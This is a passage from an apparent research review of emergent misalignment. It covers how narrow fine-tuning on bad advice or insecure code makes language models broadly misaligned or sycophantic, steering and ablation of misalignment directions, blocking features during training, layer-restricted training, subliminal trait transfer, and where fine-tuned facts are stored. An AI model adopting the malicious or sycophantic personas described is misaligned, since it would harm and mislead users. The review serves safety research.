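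But the models all started from the same weights, and some heads may carry a lot of information to the end of the prompt after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a model trained on good medical advice would help to rule this out. Haseeb and Tahir trained such a model, but they only tested the five heads taken from the misaligned medical model. Replacing the outputs of those heads in the benign model hardly changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers. The heads therefore had little harmful effect in the benign model, but they might still have ranked highest in it.

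As each model generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the base model's to test the effect on behaviour.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads contribute to misalignment, but the test covers all five, and only three are common to all the models. Much misalignment also remained, especially in the medical model. Copying the five medical heads together into the base model produced only about 22% of fine-tuning's shift towards the direction, compared with roughly half for the other two sets. The rest of the shift must come from other heads or the MLPs.

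Heads in the same position can have different functions in different models, and Haseeb and Tahir cite earlier work that found substantial overlap between circuits for different tasks. They therefore swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models and measured how strongly each model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, the swapped outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own outputs. Results for individual prompts ranged from 2% to 273%, so the heads have similar functions overall but are not interchangeable on every prompt.

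These tests used nine prompts and one training run per dataset, and none applied the swaps to answers that the models generated themselves. As in other activation patching experiments, the heads may just pass on the effects of weight changes in earlier layers.

### Blocking features during training

Ablation removes a direction from a model that is already misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to stop a model from using misalignment features while it was learning. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on bad financial advice, and used steering tests to choose 20 features at layer 20 of 32. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

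λ · max(0, z − z_base)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained, z_base is its activity in the frozen original, and λ sets the strength. For features that misalignment weakens, the two activities change places. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

The model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time without the penalty, 21% with a moderate penalty and 2.8% with a very strong one, but the very strong penalty also made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalising the 20 features from the financial model worked in other domains too. At one setting, it reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six domains, while the models' tendency to give the bad advice they had been trained on fell by only 4%. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most helped only partly.

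With longer training, misalignment returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- The features' meanings might have drifted during training, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right thing.
- The earlier layers might have found other directions at layer 20 that the 20 features did not cover.
- The layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not directly constrain, might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves.

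They consider drift unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well, although good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature kept its meaning. To test the third explanation, they froze layers 21 to 32 during training. Misalignment returned anyway, so it doesn't require changes in those layers.

They also patched activations in a model whose misalignment had returned to about 32%. When they replaced only the activations on the prompt, patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. When they replaced the layer-20 activation at each newly generated token with the base model's, misalignment fell to zero and the answers remained coherent. The later layers still had their fine-tuned weights, so the changes to those weights were not sufficient to produce misalignment either.

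Both results point to layer 20 or earlier. But the second patch replaces the whole activation, including any unrelated changes from fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which directions carried the misalignment. To identify them, the researchers repeated their search and found 20 new features at layer 20 with about 0.6 times the original set's steering effect. Blocking a larger set of 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower. Fine-tuning evidently tended to produce misalignment through the original features, but used others when those were blocked.

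Nadaf found the reckless-persona directions mentioned earlier by running the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Repeating this for many answers gave four main directions per subject area in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

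Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding these directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the model fine-tuned without them didn't learn the narrow task either, so it may have been unable to learn from the harmful data at all. The selective penalty in *BLOCK-EM* provides better evidence that a model can learn a narrow harmful behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

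Nadaf's intervention worked only when applied to activations. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients during training left misalignment at about 27%, and three attempts to edit the weights afterwards also failed. So a direction can matter in the residual stream without corresponding to a part of the weights that someone could delete.

### One persona or several routes

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can change a model's "character", a lasting disposition that affects its answers on every subject. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to ordinary questions that GPT-5 had written in the role of an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant. The evil assistant's answers caused much more misalignment than incorrect advice did, while scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

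The evil answers openly display the malice that the test measures, which makes the comparison less informative. The incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in their models, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured 40% misalignment after fine-tuning the same Llama model on bad financial advice. The two studies used different domains and scoring rules, which may explain some of the difference.

Su and colleagues also found that activations on the model's answers moved further along an "evil" direction when the answers were more evil. We would expect this if the direction controls character, but also if it only represents that the text is evil. They did not remove the direction to test which explanation is right, and they describe this evidence as correlational. They also do not claim that character is the only hidden variable behind misalignment.

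Bakman and colleagues propose how a behaviour can spread without any change in the model's character. A linear layer with weights W turns an input h into hW, so a weight change ΔW adds hΔW to its output. Similar inputs therefore get similar changes. In their models, the training and test questions had similar activations before fine-tuning and shifted in similar ways during it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also found moderate-to-high overlap between the shifts on training and test questions after narrow fine-tuning.

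They tested this by adding the average activation shift on the training questions to the base model's activations as it processed the test questions. This increased misaligned answers much more than adding a random vector did. In a second experiment, they subtracted the test questions' average activation during training, which reduced misalignment in most cases. The models still learned most of the training data, though less well than usual. The account explains which questions a learned behaviour will spread to. It explains less well why bad car advice should lead a model to recommend robbing a bank, one of the OpenAI team's examples. A persona is still the more natural explanation for that.

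Persona features help cause misalignment, since blocking a few chosen features prevents most of it and blocking random ones does not. But misaligned models probably do not all adopt the same persona along the same direction. Directions differ between datasets, different features produce different kinds of harm, and training can still produce misalignment without the features that researchers block. Fine-tuning probably strengthens whichever existing features best help the model predict its training data, and fine-tuning on similar datasets tends to strengthen the same ones.

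## Restricted training: changing only some layers

Blocking features restricts a model's activations during training. Researchers can also restrict its weights by freezing most of the network and fine-tuning the rest. They then measure how well the model learns the behaviour in the training data and how far that behaviour spreads. If it spreads when only three layers can change, changes to those layers are enough to cause the spread.

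Training only some layers predates research on emergent misalignment. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reported that fine-tuning a few neighbouring layers could work better than fine-tuning all of them when new data differed from the original training data. The best layers to train depended on how the data differed. Similarly, the best single layer to train in Gemma differed between the tasks involving functions, cities and attitudes to risk.

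Measuring both how well a layer learns the training behaviour and how far that behaviour spreads is important, because a layer that hardly learns the behaviour will hardly spread it either. A low rate of misalignment would then be little evidence of how that layer generalises.

### Misalignment from one small adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training only a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Their datasets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The adapter has few parameters, but its output is scaled up heavily. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, recreated the set-up with α = 256, which multiplies the adapter's output by 256. For their rank-32 adapters they used α = 64, which multiplies the output by only 2.

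Turner and colleagues also reported a sudden change during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes it as a phase transition, in which the model learns the direction for misalignment over a narrow window of training steps. The change shows up as a sharp turn in the path of the adapter's vectors. If v(t) is one of these vectors at step t, the measure of turning is the cosine similarity between

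v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t)

This is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if its path bends at a right angle and 1 if it doubles back. If a sharp turn reliably accompanied misalignment, researchers could find when the model became misaligned without testing its answers.

Rao and colleagues tested how robust these results were. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. In the initial experiment, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Five training steps on 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again.

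The turns in the adapter's path were also a poor guide to behaviour. Rao and colleagues saw a spike around step 200 of the first risky phase, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

The mismatch at step 200 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper compares a spike from the single-adapter run to misalignment scores from the run with adapters throughout the model. Behaviour may also change later than the weights do. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour shifted well after the gradient's size peaked. The many later peaks are harder to explain in these ways, and they suggest that a sharp turn is not a reliable sign of misalignment. None of this affects Turner and colleagues' main result, since Rao and colleagues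 also produced misalignment with a rank-1 adapter.

A tiny adapter is enough, but size can still matter. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks, with one run per rank. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3%. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies instead on a malicious persona the model already has.

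But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, training on insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank. The effect of rank therefore seems to depend on both the data and the model.

### Measuring spread against learning

Mukherjee and colleagues found a way to separate how widely a model generalises from how much it learns. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba. To teach an unsafe persona, they used bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested the models on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social problems. To teach a sycophantic persona, they used answers that agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, and again tested the models on other subjects.

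They repeated the training with many settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². This gave them models that had learned the behaviour to very different degrees. For each training subject and test subject, they then compared two rates. The in-domain rate is the share of answers on the training subject that show the persona, and the out-of-domain (OOD) rate is the share on the other subject. The two rates roughly followed

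probit(OOD rate) = intercept + slope × probit(in-domain rate)

The probit function converts a percentage into the point on a normal distribution below which that percentage of the distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, the probit of 50% is 0, the probit of 84% is about 1 and the probit of 16% is about −1. The conversion stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points can represent a large change.

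The following illustration uses an invented intercept of −1 but real slopes, taken from models trained on medical advice and tested on DIY. The steeper slope comes from training only the first three layers, and the shallower one from training only the last three.

| In-domain rate | Its probit | OOD rate with slope 0.63 | OOD rate with slope 0.37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | −1 | 5% | 9% |
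| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | 36% | 26% |
| 98% | 2 | 60% | 40% |

In the third row, for instance, the steeper slope gives −1 + 0.63 × 1 = −0.37, the probit of about 36%. The shallower slope gives −0.63, the probit of about 26%. With equal intercepts, a shallower slope reduces the spread only when the in-domain rate is above 50%. Below 50%, it slightly increases the spread.

### Most training settings keep models on the same line

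When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all layers, for nearly every pair of subjects a single line fitted the results from all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 for all ten unsafe pairs. They also tested whether a line fitted to four models could predict the fifth model's OOD rate. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. They were consistently useful for sycophancy, but in 7 of 50 tests of unsafe advice they were worse than using the fifth model's own average. One exception was OLMo, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

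LoRA rank and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, barely changed the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, slopes differed by at most 0.13 between each LoRA rank and full fine-tuning, and by at most 0.13 between different amounts of weight decay. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. These settings can therefore reduce the spread of unsafe advice, but mainly by making the model learn less of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* supports this conclusion, as it tested different learning schedules and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

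Some results from Schreiber and Goldstein seem to contradict this. They cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on insecure code. But a line in probits is a curve in ordinary percentages, so when a model has almost fully learned a behaviour, slightly less training can greatly reduce the OOD rate while still following the line. In the table above, reducing the in-domain rate from 98% to 84% cuts the OOD rate from 60% to 36% with the steeper slope. This may explain part of their result, although they measured coding performance differently and did not fit such a line.

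Drake and Eberstadt's results across ranks are a clearer exception, because a single line with a positive slope can't describe them. As rank rose, their models wrote insecure code somewhat more often but gave fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the effect of rank only on medical advice in the 14B model, so their result may not hold for insecure code or larger models.

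### Later layers spread unsafe advice less

Changing which layers were trainable had a much larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues froze all but a block of three consecutive layers and repeated the training with the block at different depths. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the lowest block was layers 0 to 2 and the highest was layers 45 to 47.

For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, each with one model and one pair of subjects. In 49 of the 50 cases, the slope trended downward as the trainable block moved deeper. For all ten pairs of subjects in Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers also gave a shallower slope than training every layer. The median difference was 0.28, about twice the largest effect of rank or weight decay.

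Training only early layers can spread the behaviour more than training the whole model. When OLMo was trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports questions, the slope was 1.15 for training the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three. But in Qwen2.5-7B, with medical training and cybersecurity questions, the slope was about 0.77 whether training changed the first three layers or the whole model.

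A shallower slope doesn't guarantee a lower OOD rate, because the intercepts can differ too. The researchers also compared pairs of runs with in-domain rates within two percentage points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last three layers gave a lower OOD rate 63% of the time, and the median difference was only about 2 points. But many of those models had learned little unsafe behaviour. When both models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions, training the last three layers gave a lower OOD rate in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

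Sycophancy showed no such depth effect. Whether the researchers trained the first or the last three layers, models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the training subject. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalises so easily that new subjects are effectively in-domain. The prompt format may partly explain this. In the published training examples, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, such as "I'm David, and I believe that…". If the test prompts have the same form, a model can generalise by learning to agree with any belief stated that way.

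The judge's broad definition of "unsafe" makes the effects look larger than they would in most studies of emergent misalignment. In a check on 547,156 answers, this judge classed 25.4% as unsafe, while the stricter scoring from the original insecure-code study classed 4.3% as misaligned. The first three layers still gave steeper slopes than the last three under the stricter scoring. However, all the test questions asked for practical advice, so "spread" here means a step from one kind of bad advice to another, which is much smaller than the step from insecure code to violent remarks.

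The depth effect also appears with harmless behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. The slope again fell as the trainable layers moved deeper. They scored answers against known correct ones, so the pattern can't be an artefact of the judge model.

### Why training and steering point to different layers

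Steering worked best at middle layers, even if early layers spread unsafe behaviour most. Mukherjee and colleagues made a steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-14B by taking the difference between average activations on safe and unsafe medical answers, as Soligo and colleagues had done. Adding these vectors to the original model produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, and often little at early or late ones. The slope between in-domain and OOD rates showed no consistent trend with depth.

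Part of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. Steering works best in the middle layers as measured by the rate of unsafe answers. Training early layers spreads behaviour most as measured by how fast the OOD rate rises with in-domain learning. A layer could easily score high on one measure and not the other. This difference doesn't explain why depth changes the slope under training but not under steering, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as an open question. The explanations below are hypotheses.

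One hypothesis is that early changes have broader effects because they pass through every later layer. The frozen layers apply the same weights to all subjects, so an early change that leads to bad medical advice may lead to bad DIY advice as well. A change in the last three layers gets almost no further processing and may do little more than alter the choice of words. But a steering vector added at an early layer also passes through every later layer, and it had little effect. The hypothesis must therefore also assume that training finds an early change that later layers turn into unsafe advice, whereas subtracting the average activations for safe and unsafe answers may not. At an early layer, the difference between those averages may mostly reflect which words the answers contain. Using gradient descent to train a steering vector at each layer, as Wang and colleagues did for functions and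 cities, would test this.

A second hypothesis is that late layers are better able to restrict a behaviour to one subject. By the end of the network, the residual stream may clearly represent that a question is about medicine, so the effect of an update there can depend on the subject. Early layers have less of this information, so changes to them apply more widely. A steering vector is the same for every question, which would explain why its slope doesn't fall with depth. The hypothesis also fits the sycophancy results, if sycophancy depends on a form of prompt that is the same for every subject.

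Neither hypothesis can depend on attention heads in particular, because Falcon Mamba has none and showed the same general decline with depth.

Experiments on subliminal learning provide some evidence for the first hypothesis. A "teacher" model with a trait such as a love of cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters throughout a Qwen student and then switched most of them off. The student kept its preference when the only active adapters were those in the MLPs of the first half of the network, applied at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Copying the outputs of these early MLPs into a model without adapters also created the preference when they were inserted at many earlier positions in the prompt, but not at the last token before the answer.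 So in this case, an early change seems to need later attention layers to have its effect.

Training only the early layers can also transfer such a trait better than training the whole network. A group of AI agents discovered this in a simulated research community, and Du and Chung (2026) confirmed it for five animals in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. With rank-128 adapters in all 28 layers, the student of a teacher model that favoured eagles chose eagles 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% before training. With adapters in only the first 14 layers, it chose them 64.8% of the time. For cats, training the first eight layers worked best of the ranges tested. Du and Chung suggest that changes to later layers interfere with the transfer. But they also cite Feng's finding that high-rank adapters can transfer traits with a suitable learning rate and enough data. The training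 settings may therefore partly explain the failure with all layers.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) found that training only the first language layer did not transfer a teacher's preference for pandas. In a model that processes images as well as text, training all the language layers on the teacher's numbers made the model choose pandas 9.9 percentage points more often than a control model, while training only the first layer made it choose them 2.6 points less often. The experiment covered one model and one animal, and a single layer may have been too little, so the result doesn't contradict the success with eight or more layers.

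Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering had different effects during and after training. Adding their misalignment direction to a finished model made it misaligned, but steering towards that direction during training did not instil the behaviour. Steering away from it while training on bad medical advice increased misalignment, from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B version. Steering in random directions caused no increase.

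These results make sense if training compensates for the added vector. Training would then change the weights less when the vector already pushes the model towards bad advice, and more when it pushes against it. Those changes would remain after the steering stops. If this explanation is right, the failure to instil misalignment doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning works without the direction.

Training early layers and steering middle layers may still act through the same direction. An update to the early layers could change the activations so that the misalignment direction appears in the middle layers, where steering adds it directly. Mukherjee and colleagues took their steering vectors from a model with LoRA adapters in every layer, so their experiment can't settle this. A better test would be to train only the first three layers, check whether the direction appears in the middle layers,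 and then remove it there to see whether the unsafe advice stops spreading.

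## Weight-swapping experiments: where newly learned facts are held

To find where ordinary fine-tuning stores new information, researchers swap weights between the original and fine-tuned models after training, then test which facts the resulting model can recall. Freezing layers before training shows only what the other layers are able to learn. Invented facts suit these experiments because each question has one right answer.

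### From John Doe to Japanese

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, trained OLMo-7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. The model already knew that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, so it had to combine a new fact with an old one. This dataset is called First-hop because the new fact is the first step:

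John Doe → Tokyo (new) → Japanese (known)

In the Second-hop dataset, the new fact comes second. The training text says that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the test asks who is mayor of the city that contains a certain temple:

temple → Tokyo (known) → John Doe (new)

Each dataset used 20 invented names and 20 cities. The researchers ranked the 20 possible answers by the model's probabilities and recorded the position of the correct one, counting from 0, so a perfect model scores 0 and guessing averages 9.5. After fine-tuning, OLMo's average rank was 0.00 on the First-hop implications and 1.80 on the Second-hop ones.

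### Informative, upstream and downstream components

Feng and colleagues treat out-of-context generalisation as a communication problem. Training writes a fact into the weights, and the model must later read it to answer a question that training never mentioned. They describe three groups of components, where a component is an attention head or MLP at one layer and token position. Informative components hold the new fact as weight changes. Upstream components process the prompt to give the informative components the right input, such as a representation of John Doe. Downstream components turn the informative components' output into the answer, for example by converting Tokyo into Japanese.

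Each group has its own causal score. Let R be the log-probability that the original model gives to the first token of the right answer. A component has weights W, input z and output y = f(z, W), and a prime marks the value in the fine-tuned model. The informative score is the gain from giving the original model the fine-tuned weights of this one component:

I = R[W ← W′] − R

The downstream score keeps the component's old weights and changes its input. The researchers work out what the component would output if it received the input it gets in the fine-tuned model, and insert that output into the original model:

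D = R[y ← f(z′, W)] − R

A component that converts cities into languages scores high here, because z′ contains Tokyo and z does not.

Upstream components are harder to find, since recognising John Doe is no help until a later layer holds the fact about him. The upstream score therefore compares how much a component matters with and without the new weights in all later layers, written L′. To measure how much it matters, the researchers replace its output with an average value y* and see how far R falls:

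U = (R[L′] − R[L′, y ← y*]) − (R − R[y ← y*])

Running every intervention for every component would take too long, so they estimated the scores from gradients:

R[v ← v₁] − R[v ← v₂] ≈ (∂R/∂v)(v₁ − v₂)

Even the estimated upstream score was too slow to compute, so the researchers used a close substitute. A linear estimate can be very inaccurate when the change is large, so the scores are better for suggesting where to look than for drawing firm conclusions.

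### Early layers for the first hop, late layers for the second

On First-hop, informative scores were highest for early and middle MLPs at the tokens of the person's name, and downstream scores were high for late MLPs and attention heads at the last token. On Second-hop, upstream scores were high for early and middle MLPs at the landmark's tokens, and informative scores were high for late MLPs at the last token. This is consistent with the model retrieving the city while it processes the name or landmark, and the second fact just before it answers.

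To test this picture, the researchers divided OLMo into its first 24 layers ("early") and last 8 ("late"). They either reset one part to its original weights after training or trained only one part from the start. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| Model | First-hop facts | First-hop implications | Second-hop facts | Second-hop implications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
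| All layers trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Early layers reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Late layers reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| Only early layers trained | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Only late layers trained | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Either part of the network can learn the facts perfectly, but how the model can use them depends on which part learned them. If only the late layers have learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model can output this fact, but it retrieves the city too late to then retrieve the language. If only the early layers have learned who the mayor of Tokyo is, the model can answer that question directly but mostly fails when it has to infer the city from a temple.

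This complicates the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that training early layers spreads unsafe advice more than training late ones. The First-hop results agree with that finding, since an early change can feed into whatever the later layers already do, but the Second-hop results show the opposite pattern. How well training a layer generalises seems to depend on whether the new information has to come before or after the computation it combines with.

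Oddly, training only the late layers gave a better Second-hop result (0.50) than training all layers (1.80). *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that when a model answers a question about a single fact, its late layers don't need information from the subject's position, because they only turn an answer from the early layers into a word. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the late layers to look those facts up, as they must to answer a two-hop question. Freezing OLMo's early layers may have forced its late layers to learn the lookup.

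The same idea may help explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could not combine two new facts about fictional couples. In their staged experiment, they put the second fact in layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer Llama model. If Llama resembles OLMo, most of that range is too early for a fact needed for the second hop. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the second fact in the last eight layers.

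*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to the form in which a fact is stored rather than its depth in the model. It concludes that fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to output, while the second hop needs to read it as an entity. When the facts were written in the form the model reads, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew.

A fact may also take time to reach the layers where the model can use it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) examined models that had just memorised two facts and could not yet combine them. Routing information from certain layers into certain others let the models combine the facts, so they had stored the necessary information, but in layers where they could not use it for this. With more training, the information spread to more layers, and in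 the successful runs the models eventually combined the facts without the rerouting. But memorising the facts makes the training loss very small, which leaves little pressure for the weights to change further.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that the pattern of an early first hop and a late second hop cannot explain how models process questions with more than two hops. It also found signs that weaker models rely more on direct associations between the question and the answer, which would skip the intermediate steps.

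### How a model learns to use facts it has not met yet

Training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" only rewards the model for predicting "Tokyo", so it is not obvious why the fact should be stored in a form that the rest of the network can use. Feng and colleagues propose that models learn to use stored facts during pre-training, when an implication of a fact appears after the fact itself has been learned. The model could memorise the implication separately, or it could learn to derive it from the stored fact. Learning to derive it would produce upstream and downstream components that fit the way training stores facts, so they would also work for new facts. If the implication appears before the fact, the model can only memorise it.

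This hypothesis predicts that the order of the training data matters. To test that, the researchers made up a new kind of implication that OLMo could not have learned before. They paired 20 cities with 20 animals, such as Tokyo with the tiger, and invented two verbs, "dax" and "wug". Anyone who "dax" a city also "wug" its animal, so a model that learns "John Doe dax Tokyo" should infer that he "wug" the tiger. They trained copies of the model on 80 such facts and their implications, with the facts first, the implications first, or both mixed together.

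All three copies learned the training data. The researchers then taught each one 20 new "dax" facts and tested the matching "wug" implications. The copies that had seen the facts first or mixed did much better than the copy that had seen the implications first. So models with the same training data, all of which they had learned, differed in how they generalised from new facts. (Theorists have also analysed this kind of task in a model with a single layer.)

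The copy trained on implications first still improved a little on new implications, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, training on facts first was better or about equal, and with some settings both orders worked to a similar degree. Feng and colleagues accept that another, unknown mechanism probably contributes.

The hypothesis also predicts that the ability to derive implications should be separable from the facts themselves. When the facts come first, the second half of training should be when the model learns to turn cities into animals. The researchers took the weight change from that half and added it to a model trained on counterfactual facts, in which the same names went with different cities:

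W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

Here W_F is the model trained on the original facts, W_F,Impl is the same model after it is also trained on their implications, and W_F′ is the model trained on the counterfactual facts. Suppose the original data included "John Doe dax Tokyo" and "John Doe wug the tiger", and W_F′ has learned "Jane Doe dax Tokyo". If the graft contains a general link from Tokyo to the tiger, the combined model should predict "Jane Doe wug the tiger".

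| Model | Counterfactual facts | Their implications | Original implications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual facts only | 0.00 | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the graft | 0.10 | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With the control graft | 0.32 | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The control graft, which is the weight change from training on the original implications alone, transferred the memorised answers and almost nothing else. The main graft lowered the rank for the counterfactual implications from 9.13 to 1.13, although no model had trained on them. This drop is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because memorised answers could not produce it. The 3.30 in the last column shows that the model had also memorised some of the original implications, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen appear to have memorised more.

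The evidence about which components are responsible for this ability is weaker. After teaching the grafted model new facts, Feng and colleagues compared the components that had high downstream scores with those that the graft relied on. The two measures were only slightly correlated.

These effects also depend heavily on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁵, OLMo learned the facts as well as it did at 3 × 10⁻⁶ but did significantly worse on their implications. Two studies could easily reach different conclusions about whether a model generalises because one used a slightly higher learning rate.

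### Swapping weights one token at a time

Resetting a layer's weights affects every position in the prompt, so it cannot show whether the model retrieves a fact while reading a name or just before answering. Activation patching can target a single position, but it cannot distinguish retrieving a fact from passing it along. For example, a model fine-tuned on an invented film might be given the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". If copying its vector at "with" after layer 20 into the original model produces the right co-star, the fine-tuned model may have retrieved the fact at "with", in layer 20 or earlier, or retrieved it at the actor's name and passed it along.

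Nief and colleagues designed dynamic weight grafting to avoid this. They leave the vector alone and change the weights that process it. An earlier version of their paper, *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), gives the rule for a component c at token t as

θ_c(t) = θ_c(original) if γ_c(t) = 0, and θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1

The model processes the prompt one token at a time, and the researchers choose γ for each component and token. They might use the fine-tuned weights for "Brad Pitt", the original weights for "starred in a movie" and the fine-tuned weights again for "with". The model saves each token's attention keys and values, so later tokens attend to keys and values computed with the weights chosen for the earlier tokens.

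*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) uses a related method that swaps the keys and values saved from earlier tokens between the original and fine-tuned models, without swapping any weights. This separates fine-tuning's effect on how the model processes those tokens from its effect on how the model processes new ones.

### Enrichment and recall

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL) on about 10,000 short texts covering 1,000 invented films. They gave each model one actor's name and asked for the co-star. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

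Using the fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the performance in all four models. Using them everywhere except those two places reduced accuracy almost to zero, about the same as in the original model. So the model needs the fine-tuned weights in at least one of those places.

The researchers describe two routes. In enrichment, the fine-tuned weights add the new information to the stream at the actor's name, and the original weights can then extract it. In recall, the original weights process the name without adding anything about the film, and the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token. Recall alone reached 53% in Gemma, and enrichment alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the two older models, but the four models differ in too many ways to say why.

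A top-five score makes the single routes look stronger than they are. In the paper's five random examples of Gemma with recall alone, the right name was among the five most likely tokens four times but came first only once. In one case, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 90% and the right name less than 1%. With gentler fine-tuning and some ordinary text mixed in, the pattern was the same but each route alone was weaker. Training on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films also gave similar results with weaker single routes.

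The tokens between the actor's name and the last token also contribute something. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, using the fine-tuned weights everywhere except the actor's name worked much better than using them at the last token alone. But the tokens in between have almost no effect unless the fine-tuned weights are also used at the name or the last token.

The last token in the example prompt is "with", the preposition that belongs to "starred", so recall might depend on that word rather than on its position at the end. The researchers checked this with a question whose answer began "An actor named" and found similar results.

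### What recall uses

To find the components responsible for recall, Nief and colleagues had to separate knowing a fact from knowing how to answer this sort of question. They used the reversal curse, training one model on each pair of actors in both orders and another on the same kind of text in only one order, so the second could not answer in the other order. They then moved individual components from the first model into the second at the last token.

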